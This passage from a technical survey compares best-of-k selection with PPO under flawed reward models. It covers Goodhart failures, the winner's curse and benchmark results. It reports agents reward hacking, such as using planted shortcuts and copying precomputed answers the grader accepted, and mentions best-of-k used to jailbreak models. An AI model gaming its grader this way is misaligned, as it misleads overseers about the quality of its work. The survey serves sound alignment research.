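Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned, and an agent trained with PPO leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task did substantially better, and in the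 other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

### What weakens the protection

A small KL divergence offers much less protection than a small density ratio. Best-of-16 is 1.84 nats from the base model and returns the 1-in-1,000 exploit 1.6% of the time. Another method, also 1.84 nats from the base model, could return it 36% of the time if it changed only how often that exploit appears. Under Wahi's general inequality, if the reward model's errors lie in a range of width M, a policy's average error can exceed the base model's by at most M√(KL/2). This limit is 0.56M at k = 4. From k = 20 onwards it is more than M, so it adds no constraint. Defenders of selection should therefore cite the density ratio rather than the low KL.

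The density-ratio limit weakens too as k grows. At k = 1,000, it allows an exploit that appears in 1 in 1,000 samples to appear in every selected answer, and the actual rate is 63%. With enough samples and a score that favours it, selection can bring out behaviour that a model almost never shows. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers have used best-of-k to jailbreak models, or get harmful answers despite their safety training, and that an adversarial score makes this effective.

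Selecting several times within one task raises the limit above k. Suppose an agent solves a problem in five steps and keeps the best of four candidates at each step. Each selection can multiply the probability of a bad choice by up to 4, so the limit for the whole solution is 4^5, or 1,024. Repeated rounds of selection and training can compound in the same way.

All of these limits are multiples of the base rate. If 10% of the base model's answers are exploits that get the top score, best-of-16 returns an exploit 81% of the time. A low average across prompts can hide a high rate on some of them. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 might come from a rate of 1 in 10 on the hardest 1% of prompts and zero elsewhere, and best-of-16 would then return exploits on most of those hard prompts.

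### How often current models hack without selection

Measurements suggest that exploits aren't always rare, at least when models work as agents with tools. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games, including a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code and a file containing the opponent's instructions. Nobody told the models to use them. Across 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 17.2% of three-game runs included at least one hack, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate test of five models, hacking generally increased as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

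If every run had a 17.2% chance of a hack, and hacked runs always scored highest, best-of-4 would return a hacked run 53% of the time and best-of-16 95% of the time. Both figures are probably too high, because hack rates varied a lot between games, which lowers the average after selection, and hacked runs don't always score highest. Roth and colleagues deliberately made the shortcuts available, so their rates don't show how often a chatbot's answers exploit a reward model's flaws. That rate depends on the reward model, so developers would have to measure it for their own models.

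*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found lower rates. It tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on multi-step work such as analysing logs and speeding up code. The models took illegitimate shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of standard tasks and 1.2% to 22.3% of harder versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 0% on the standard tasks, but the sample was small enough that the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, best-of-16 could return an exploit up to 19% of the time, so finding no exploits in single samples is weak evidence that selection won't return any.

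Some exploits score the same as honest work, not higher. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them instead of searching the log, and the grader marked the answers correct. Under a pass/fail score, that run ties with an honest success and beats an honest failure. If 5% of runs copy the answer and 60% solve the task honestly, best-of-16 with random tie-breaking returns a copied answer about 8% of the time. If only 5% solve it honestly, the figure rises to 41%. Developers are most tempted to raise k on hard tasks of this kind.

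The most recent evidence also comes from hard tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult problems from large open-source projects, in a sealed environment with no leaked solutions. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, for instance by searching the project's history for the later fix, but Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. The attempts could not succeed in this environment. Gui gives no overall rate and didn't test OpenAI's models. Gui attributes the habit to reinforcement learning in environments where the answer did leak.

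Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models supports that explanation. The models share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly on example answers and took shortcuts 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning and took them 13.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning may not account for the entire gap, because the models' post-training differed throughout. Still, the base model in a best-of-k system today has often already been trained with reinforcement learning, so selection can multiply exploits that earlier training made common. At a rate of 13.9%, even best-of-4 could return an exploit 45% of the time.

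## Why the highest-scoring candidate tends to carry a scoring error

The top-scoring candidate tends to be overrated even when the reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 16 is too high by 1.77 on average, because the scores differ only in their errors and the highest score is the one with the largest upward error.

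### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. Bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins and usually pays too much. Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-k selection.

Real candidates differ in both quality and scoring error, so choosing the highest score usually selects for both. In the simplest case, the score is quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best-of-100 winner has an average score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average, or about 1.8. The score therefore overstates the gain in quality by a factor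 of two.

The answers keep getting better as k grows, with a quality gain of 1.2 at k = 16, 1.8 at k = 100 and 2.3 at k = 1,000. The noise makes selection less efficient. A perfect scorer would gain as much from 16 samples as this one gains from 100.

Gao and colleagues derived a general rule for how the gain divides. If quality is normal with mean 0, and the error is independent, normal and also has mean 0, then an answer with score s has expected quality

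$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

Raising the error variance from 1 to 4 cuts quality's share of the winner's average score from a half to a fifth. The best-of-100 winner then has a higher average score (5.6) but lower average quality (1.1), so a higher winning score can be a sign of a worse reward model.

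This kind of error is easy to correct for in principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses optimising imperfect measures, suggests "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each score towards the average by the fraction above. If every score is equally noisy, though, shrinking leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-k returns the same answer and the developer only gets a more accurate estimate of its quality. Shrinking can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with error variance 4 implies an expected quality of 0.6, while a score of 2 with error variance 0.25 implies 1.6.

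Independent errors also can't make selection worse than no selection, however large they are. Among answers with the same error, say +2, a higher score always means higher quality, so favouring high scores can't lower their average quality. This holds for every size of error, and therefore for all the answers together. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas proved this for answers above a score threshold in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical forum post, and the argument also applies to best-of-k because best-of-k gives more weight to higher scores. So if average quality at some k falls below its level at k = 1, the reward model's errors must depend on the quality of the answers.

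### Rare, very large errors

Even when errors are independent, quality can still rise and then fall as k grows if a few errors are very large. Suppose the score equals quality, which is again normal with variance 1, except that a glitch adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000 regardless of its quality. A set of 100 candidates usually contains no glitched answer, and the selected answer has an average quality of 2.27. At k = 3,000, there are typically about three glitched answers, and they outscore all the others. Selection then returns the best of about three random answers, and average quality drops to 0.89. At k = 10,000, it recovers to 1.50 because selection returns the best of about ten glitched answers.

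The recovery happens because all the glitches are the same size. If errors instead have a heavy tail, larger and rarer errors keep appearing as k increases. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as when an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for large x.

An extra point of quality helps an answer reach a high score much more when the scoring error has a light tail than when it has a heavy one. With normal error of variance 1, an answer of quality 0 needs an error above 4 to score above 4, while an answer of quality 1 needs an error above 3, which is 43 times as likely. With the 1/x³ tail and a score of 30, the two answers need errors above 30 and above 29, and the second is only 11% more likely. Answers that score above 30 under this heavy tail are only about 0.1 better on average than the base model's average answer,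 and this advantage shrinks as the score rises.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It considers answers whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit, and assumes that the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality returns to the base model's level, so the optimisation is wasted. If the error's tail is light enough, average quality rises without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound. The paper calls the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

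How much of the winning score comes from error depends on the relative weight of the tails of quality and error. If both have identical heavy tails, quality still accounts for half of the average winning score, by symmetry, but a typical winner is either excellent or hugely overrated, and rarely a mix of the two.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the tail of the error is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

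Heavy tails are potentially a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for selection at moderate k. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed scores, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence. With the 1/x³ tail, the base model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model raises the average score by at least 10 points, though its other answers are no better than before. This policy is only 0.15 nats from the base model. Best-of-2 is farther away, at 0.19 nats, but can at most double the rate of these answers, to two in a billion. The theorem doesn't show that PPO would find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence.

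Heavy tails don't seem to be the main problem with the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores for random token strings also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so unlikely under Llama that using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

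These results cover two fairly small reward models, and 16,000 samples provide little information about errors rarer than about one in 16,000. For values of k that are practical for most developers, the results are still reassuring about independent outliers. They are much less reassuring about errors that depend on the answer, because the distribution of scores can look ordinary even when the wrong answers have the high scores. For example, reversing the order of a perfect scorer's top 5% of answers would leave a histogram of its scores unchanged.

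### Errors that depend on the answer

A reward model can be right on average at every level of quality and still make selection harmful. Suppose 90% of answers have quality 1 and accurate scores. The other 10% are bluffs with quality −1, and the reward model scores each of them 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with equal probability. The bluffs' average score is −1, which is correct, but half of them score 4 and beat every good answer. Average quality is 0.8 without selection, but picking the highest-scoring answer lowers it to −0.12 at k = 16 and −0.92 at k = 64.

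*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* makes the same point with a different construction, in which poor answers have larger errors than good ones and so can get the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example, in which answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1) have noisy scores and all others have exact scores. If the noise were normal and independent of quality, the gain would grow without bound as the score threshold rose, but here it approaches a finite limit. They give that limit as 0, meaning no gain, but the correct value appears to be 1, because an answer at the top of the middling range needs the smallest error to reach a very high score. Either way, unbiased scores aren't enough to protect against selection.

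Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can fail:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing high values also chooses lucky noise. The normal example above is of this kind.
- Extremal: the measure tracked the goal in the cases people observed, but optimisation reaches cases where the relationship is different. Wind gauges that read too low beyond their design limit are an example.
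- Causal: someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching anyone anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals acts on the measure. In a possibly apocryphal story, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Best-of-k is vulnerable mainly to regressional and extremal Goodhart failures. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model accepts every state whose measure exceeds a threshold, much as selection keeps high-scoring answers. This kind of selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures, but causal failures require an intervention.

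Best-of-k and PPO respond differently to a reward model that favours long answers. Gao and colleagues imagine that informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Best-of-k picks longer answers from those the base model would have written anyway, and these still tend to be more informative. PPO can change how the model writes, so it can learn to pad answers without making them more informative. This is essentially davidad's argument for filtering, and it is a good argument about causal failures, but it doesn't cover extremal ones. If the longest answers in the base model's ordinary output are rambling and wrong, best-of-k will select them when k is large enough, even without any padding.

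Gao and colleagues studied models in 2022 that were not capable of adversarial failures, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. Some current models look for shortcuts without being told to, as the agents in Thaman's and Gui's experiments did. If a base model already writes its answers to please a grader, the candidates may contain deliberate errors, which neither random noise nor unlucky extrapolation describes well.

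Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their experiments, in which true quality eventually fell as the proxy score rose. Normally distributed noise alone can't cause such a fall, so they attributed it mainly to extremal failures, in which the reward model scores answers unlike its training data. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so they think the best explanation is that errors and quality are statistically dependent. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find such errors in open reward models.

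The remedy depends on the cause of the error. In Gao and colleagues' model of reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of data collection, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reduces the extremal part of the loss but not the regressional part. Fresh comparisons help because they cover the kinds of answers that optimisation has started to favour.

### A worked example with five answers

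The five-answer example from Wahi, mentioned earlier, is small enough to show the exact effect of every k:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Score from proxy A | Score from proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the three common answers and badly overrates the two rare ones. On the base model's own output, its scores have a correlation of 0.93 with true quality, which would look excellent in most evaluations. The results of selection follow from the exact best-of-k probabilities given earlier:

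| k | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 64 | 7% | 65% | 27% | 0.933 | 0.354 |
| 512 | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% | 0.994 | 0.123 |

Up to k = 8, selection mostly replaces the worthless answer a with the good answer c. Beyond that, it replaces c with d and then d with e. From about k = 87, users would be better off without selection. Average quality below the base model's level indicates dependent errors, and the errors here are clearly dependent because they are large only for d and e. The failure is extremal because d and e make up only 4% of the base model's output, but a modest k makes them most of what users see.

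Proxy B overrates the most common answer instead. Its largest error is the same size as proxy A's (0.9), but selection does harm from the start. The average score still rises from 0.75 at k = 1 to 0.89 at k = 4, so someone watching only the score would think selection was working.

Proxy B is worse to use, but its error is easier to catch because half of a random sample of answers would show it. Finding proxy A's error requires looking at answers with unusually high scores, which a random sample mostly misses.

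Khalaf and colleagues used a small language model to generate 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, then deliberately corrupted the proxy scores among the top 5% to 20% so that they fell as true quality rose. The other scores stayed accurate. Under best-of-k, true quality rose at first and then declined, and corrupting a larger share of the scores caused more reward hacking.

### How many times quality can turn

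All four of the patterns that Khalaf and colleagues distinguish can occur, as the examples in the table show.

| Pattern | Average quality as k grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Independent normal noise |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Wahi's proxy A |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls, then rises | Quality is 1 in the bottom half of scores and the top 1%, and 0 in between: 0.51 at k = 1, 0.07 at k = 6, 0.63 at k = 100 |
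| Immediate decline | Falls | Wahi's proxy B |

They also state a theorem that these are the only possibilities. For any true quality that is bounded and non-negative, average quality under best-of-k would either move in one direction as k grows or have exactly one turning point. If this holds, a developer who saw quality peak at k = 20 could stop there, knowing that no larger k would do better.

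As worded, the theorem is false. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Since the winner falls below percentile u with probability u^k, average quality is

$$Q(k) = 0.9^k - 0.5^k + 1 - 0.999^k$$

Quality is 0.40 at k = 1, 0.61 at k = 3, 0.05 at k = 50 and 0.99 at k = 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. It also changed direction twice in the earlier glitch example, and would still do so if it were capped at some large value.

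Khalaf and colleagues' proof misapplies a standard result about averages. The result limits how many times an average can change sign as k varies, provided the function being averaged stays the same. In the proof, that function changes with k.

The theorem holds with one more condition. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at score percentile u. If q has at most one turning point as the score rises, then average quality has at most one turning point as k rises. For smooth q, the reason is visible in the rate at which quality changes with k:

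$$\frac{dQ}{dk} = \int_0^1 q'(u)\, u^k \log\frac{1}{u}\, du$$

Here q′(u) is the slope of quality at percentile u, and the weight multiplying it is never negative. As k grows, this weight shifts towards the highest scores. If quality improves with the score up to some percentile and worsens beyond it, a larger k moves weight from the positive slopes to the negative ones, so the total can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. If quality falls first and then rises, the same argument works with the signs reversed. In the counterexample, quality rises, falls and rises again with the score, so this argument doesn't rule out the same pattern in Q(k).

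Khalaf and colleagues also offer a quick test for which pattern applies, based on whether quality is rising or falling at the very bottom and the very top of the score range. The slope at the top determines what happens at very large k. The slope at the bottom is less useful, because it describes what happens as k approaches 0, and real selection starts at k = 1. For example, if quality rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the lowest 20% of scores and then falls steadily back to 0 over the rest, their rule predicts reward hacking with an initial improvement, but average quality drops from 0.50 at k = 1 to 0.40 at k = 2.

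How often real reward models meet the extra condition is an empirical question, and averaging over prompts makes it harder to meet. On an easy prompt, good answers might lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles, with slick but wrong ones above them. On a hard prompt, only the top 0.1% might be correct. Each prompt meets the condition on its own, but on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, average quality is 0.20, 0.30, 0.03 and 0.50 at the same four values of k, half that of the counterexample. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing k, looks for a point where quality stops changing, so on this benchmark it could select either the small peak at k = 3 or the trough near k = 45.

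## Best-of-k and PPO compared in experiments

Gao and colleagues ran PPO and best-of-k selection against the same reward models and found that both methods first raised quality and then lowered it. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that pattern. Which method performs better has varied with the measure used and with the quality of the preference labels.

### A stand-in for human judgement

Measuring how answer quality changes as optimisation gets stronger would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A language model from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers to a broad mix of instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of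 these choices. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter base model's answers against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-k selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

The training labels always favored the answer that the gold model scored higher, so they had none of the noise and disagreement found in labels from human annotators.

### The two curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and let a gold score of 0 mean the base model's average. The gold scores closely followed

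$$\text{best-of-}k:\quad d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO:}\quad d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxy reward models had smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k formula using values of k up to 1,000, then found that it still predicted the results at k = 60,000. They doubt that the PPO formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

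The slope of the best-of-k curve is α − 2βd, so gold quality peaks at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Suppose quality peaks at k = 32, or about 2.5 nats. The formula then puts selection back at the base model's level at about 10 nats, which takes roughly 60,000 samples.

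PPO can overshoot much more easily. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a run that peaks at step 1,000 has lost its entire gain by about step 2,700. A developer can easily train for 2.7 times too long, but is unlikely to use 60,000 samples when 32 would be enough. This is an advantage of selection, but it comes from the compute that sampling requires, not from resistance to the reward model's errors.

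### Why equal KL divergence misleads

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-k both improved and overoptimised at much smaller KL divergences than PPO. The table illustrates such curves with made-up coefficients (α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-k, α = 0.5 and β = 0.17 for PPO).

| KL divergence, in nats | k needed | Gold score, best-of-k | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
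| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 1.06 |

Best-of-k selection looks better than PPO at a KL distance of 4 nats but far worse at 16. PPO's gold score peaks at 1.18, at about 49 nats, a distance that best-of-k could never reach in practice.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how hard different methods optimise. Some changes to a language model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. PPO seems to make many such changes, perhaps because most of these runs had no KL penalty to discourage them. Best-of-k selection changes the outputs only through the reward model's ranking.

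At the same KL divergence, best-of-k has usually optimised more against the reward model than PPO has. A small divergence is therefore weak evidence that best-of-k has optimised only a little.

### What the other yardsticks show

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the scores, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score. Its gold score then peaked higher than best-of-k's.

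The early part of that plot supports a modest version of the claim that selection is safer, because at low proxy scores more of the apparent gain was real with selection than with PPO. But the difference was small, and selection's gold quality still peaked and then fell. PPO's peak gold quality was also higher than selection's.

The experiment didn't compare the methods at equal compute. Very large values of k require a lot of compute even for small models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 700 GPU-hours, or 42 minutes of GPU time per prompt.

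A stronger base model didn't protect against the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues also tested a 6-billion-parameter base model, which wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their other PPO runs because it only acted like early stopping and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They therefore compared best-of-k with a version of PPO that few people used for this purpose at the time. They also kept mostly default settings, so a better-tuned PPO might have behaved differently.

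### When the gold model is wrong

The gold model makes mistakes of its own. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-k selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| k | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
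| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 solved the riddle, and every larger k in the table gave a wrong answer. The gold model scored the wrong answer, a pothole, above the correct one, a sponge. A gold score can therefore fail to reflect an error that any reader would notice, though one riddle isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, and gold scores on individual questions are much more erratic than the averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

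### Human judges favoured a different method each time

Two early projects had people judge both methods, and they reached opposite results.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to imitate people answering questions with a web browser. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and used it for both PPO and best-of-k selection. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) worked with a much smaller model, LLaMA 7B, on single-turn instructions. For 805 instructions, crowdworkers compared its answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

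| | Nakano and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Opponent | The imitation-trained model | Davinci003 |
| Win rate before optimisation | 50%, by definition | 44.3% |
| Win rate with best-of-k | 68% | 50.7% |
| Win rate with PPO | 58% | 55.1% |

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the WebGPT figures imply that best-of-64 would beat PPO about 61% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons besides the extra computation and the chance to visit more websites. Their reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-k systems, so its scores were probably more reliable on answers chosen by selection than on the kinds that PPO drifts towards. PPO also needed tuning, which selection didn't.

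Under that explanation, selection's resistance to reward hacking depends partly on the reward model's training data. Its advantage over PPO might shrink if the reward model were trained on PPO's answers. WebGPT also provides little evidence about strong selection, since its largest k was 64.

Applying best-of-k to the PPO model's answers was little better than applying it to the imitation model's. Nakano and colleagues note that PPO and best-of-k both optimize against the same reward model, and that PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from.

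In AlpacaFarm, PPO's lead of 4.4 percentage points over best-of-k is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance. The value of k behind the human result is also unclear. The main results table lists k as 1,024, but another table and the text give a 51% human win rate for best-of-16. Crowdworkers preferred longer answers, and both methods produced them. The average answer grew from 278 characters before optimisation to 570 with best-of-16, and PPO's answers were longer still. Some of the improvement under either method may therefore come from padding that the judges rewarded.

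When Dubois and colleagues used labels from human annotators, both PPO and best-of-k overoptimised, with win rates rising and then falling as they trained PPO for longer or increased k. When they repeated the experiment with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which was far more consistent than human annotators, win rates no longer fell. Best-of-1,024 then looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels. A developer who tested selection only with the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that k could safely be very large.

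### With and without label noise

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the effect of noise more directly. It optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter open Pythia model and used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter human-preference model as the gold model. It trained one set of proxies on clean labels and another on labels with 25% reversed, to imitate disagreement among annotators. Best-of-k went up to k = 12,500 and PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

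They reproduced the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found, using open models instead of OpenAI's. For best-of-k, the decline was hard to see with clean labels, even at the largest k they could run, but it was visible with 25% label noise. Together with the AlpacaFarm results, this suggests that the safe range for k depends heavily on how reliable the labels are. The noisy condition is also the more realistic one.

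PPO with a single reward model also overoptimised. In the noisy condition, a KL penalty could prevent this by itself, but only at a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. (Combining several reward models worked better, for both methods.)

The two methods failed in different ways. When a prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-12,500 named the right one but added an irrelevant claim about direct flights from San Francisco. The PPO model also named the right airport, but then repeatedly called it "a major hub" in a long paragraph. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the PPO model also repeated itself, while selection produced a short and rather empty comparison with the sky. These are only two examples, but they fit the earlier point that PPO, unlike selection, can change how a model writes.

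The choice of reward model also mattered, even among proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise under best-of-k, while others with lower losses did. Developers therefore can't rely on validation loss to pick a reward model that will avoid this.

These experiments don't cleanly rank the two methods, because they were designed to test ensembles and their KL figures for PPO and best-of-k are on different scales. The formula for best-of-k gives 8.4 nats at k = 12,500, while PPO runs often reached 100 or more. But the PPO figure is an average of half the squared log ratio, which approximates the KL divergence well only when the trained policy is close to the initial model. A log ratio of 10, for instance, counts as 50, so the estimator may account for part of PPO's apparently much larger KL.

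### Newer models

In recent PPO runs, the reward model's score still rises while quality falls, but not on every model. Besides the Gemma 2 models discussed earlier, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. They also repeated the experiment with GRPO, which has no value model. GPT-5-nano judged the answers.

| Base model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Score keeps rising, win rate slowly falls | Mostly stable, slight divergence late on |
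| Gemma2-9B | Reward hacking, then collapse | Mild reward hacking late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Reward hacking, then collapse | Win rate falls from 68% to 52% as the score rises |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No clear reward hacking | No clear reward hacking, win rate reaches 84% |

Under GRPO, the collapses disappeared, but the reward hacking on Llama 3.1 remained. This is some of the clearest evidence that a more stable optimiser doesn't fix a flawed reward model, and it weakens the argument that best-of-k selection is safe because it is stable.

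The Qwen3 result is the main exception. That PPO run had the same length and learning rate as the Llama run that collapsed, so stopping sooner doesn't explain why it didn't collapse. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive. But each reward model started from the corresponding base model, so the Qwen3 reward model may also have had fewer errors to exploit.

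After one pass of plain PPO on a different dataset, Gemma2-2B's average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, had dropped from 4.6 to 1.9, and its answers had more than doubled in length. When a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with one to Las Vegas, a model trained this way praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate. Gao and colleagues' 2022 finding that the penalty didn't help is compatible with this result, because they compared runs at equal KL divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training. A penalty that acts like early stopping would help only in the second comparison.

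Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, saw an even earlier failure with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Under PPO with an ordinary reward model, the proxy score trended upwards while the gold score rose briefly and then collapsed. The reward model may have been unusually poor, since the same kind of model, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, agreed with annotators only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Neither this experiment nor the one by Fu and colleagues included best-of-k.

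Overoptimisation also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tried seven penalty strengths on Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

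The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO and the one they fitted to best-of-k, a quadratic in d, both fit these win rates well. The difference between the formulas may therefore be weaker evidence of a difference between the methods than it seemed in 2022.

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant recent test of best-of-k selection. For each of 300 prompts, the team sampled up to 405 answers from two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Proxy reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B selected the best answers, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold score. With several ordinary proxies, the gold score stopped improving or began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 2, which corresponds to k of about 19. With Li and colleagues' own reward model, it kept improving up to k = 405. Selection with an ordinary reward model can therefore stop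 helping or do harm at values of k that developers actually use, even on a fairly modern language model, but the safe limit depends on the reward model.

Li and colleagues also ran PPO, but on a different language model, and measured its accuracy on nine benchmarks. With their reward model, the average rose from 55.7 to 58.6. An accuracy figure on one model and a gold score on another don't show which method exploited the reward model less.

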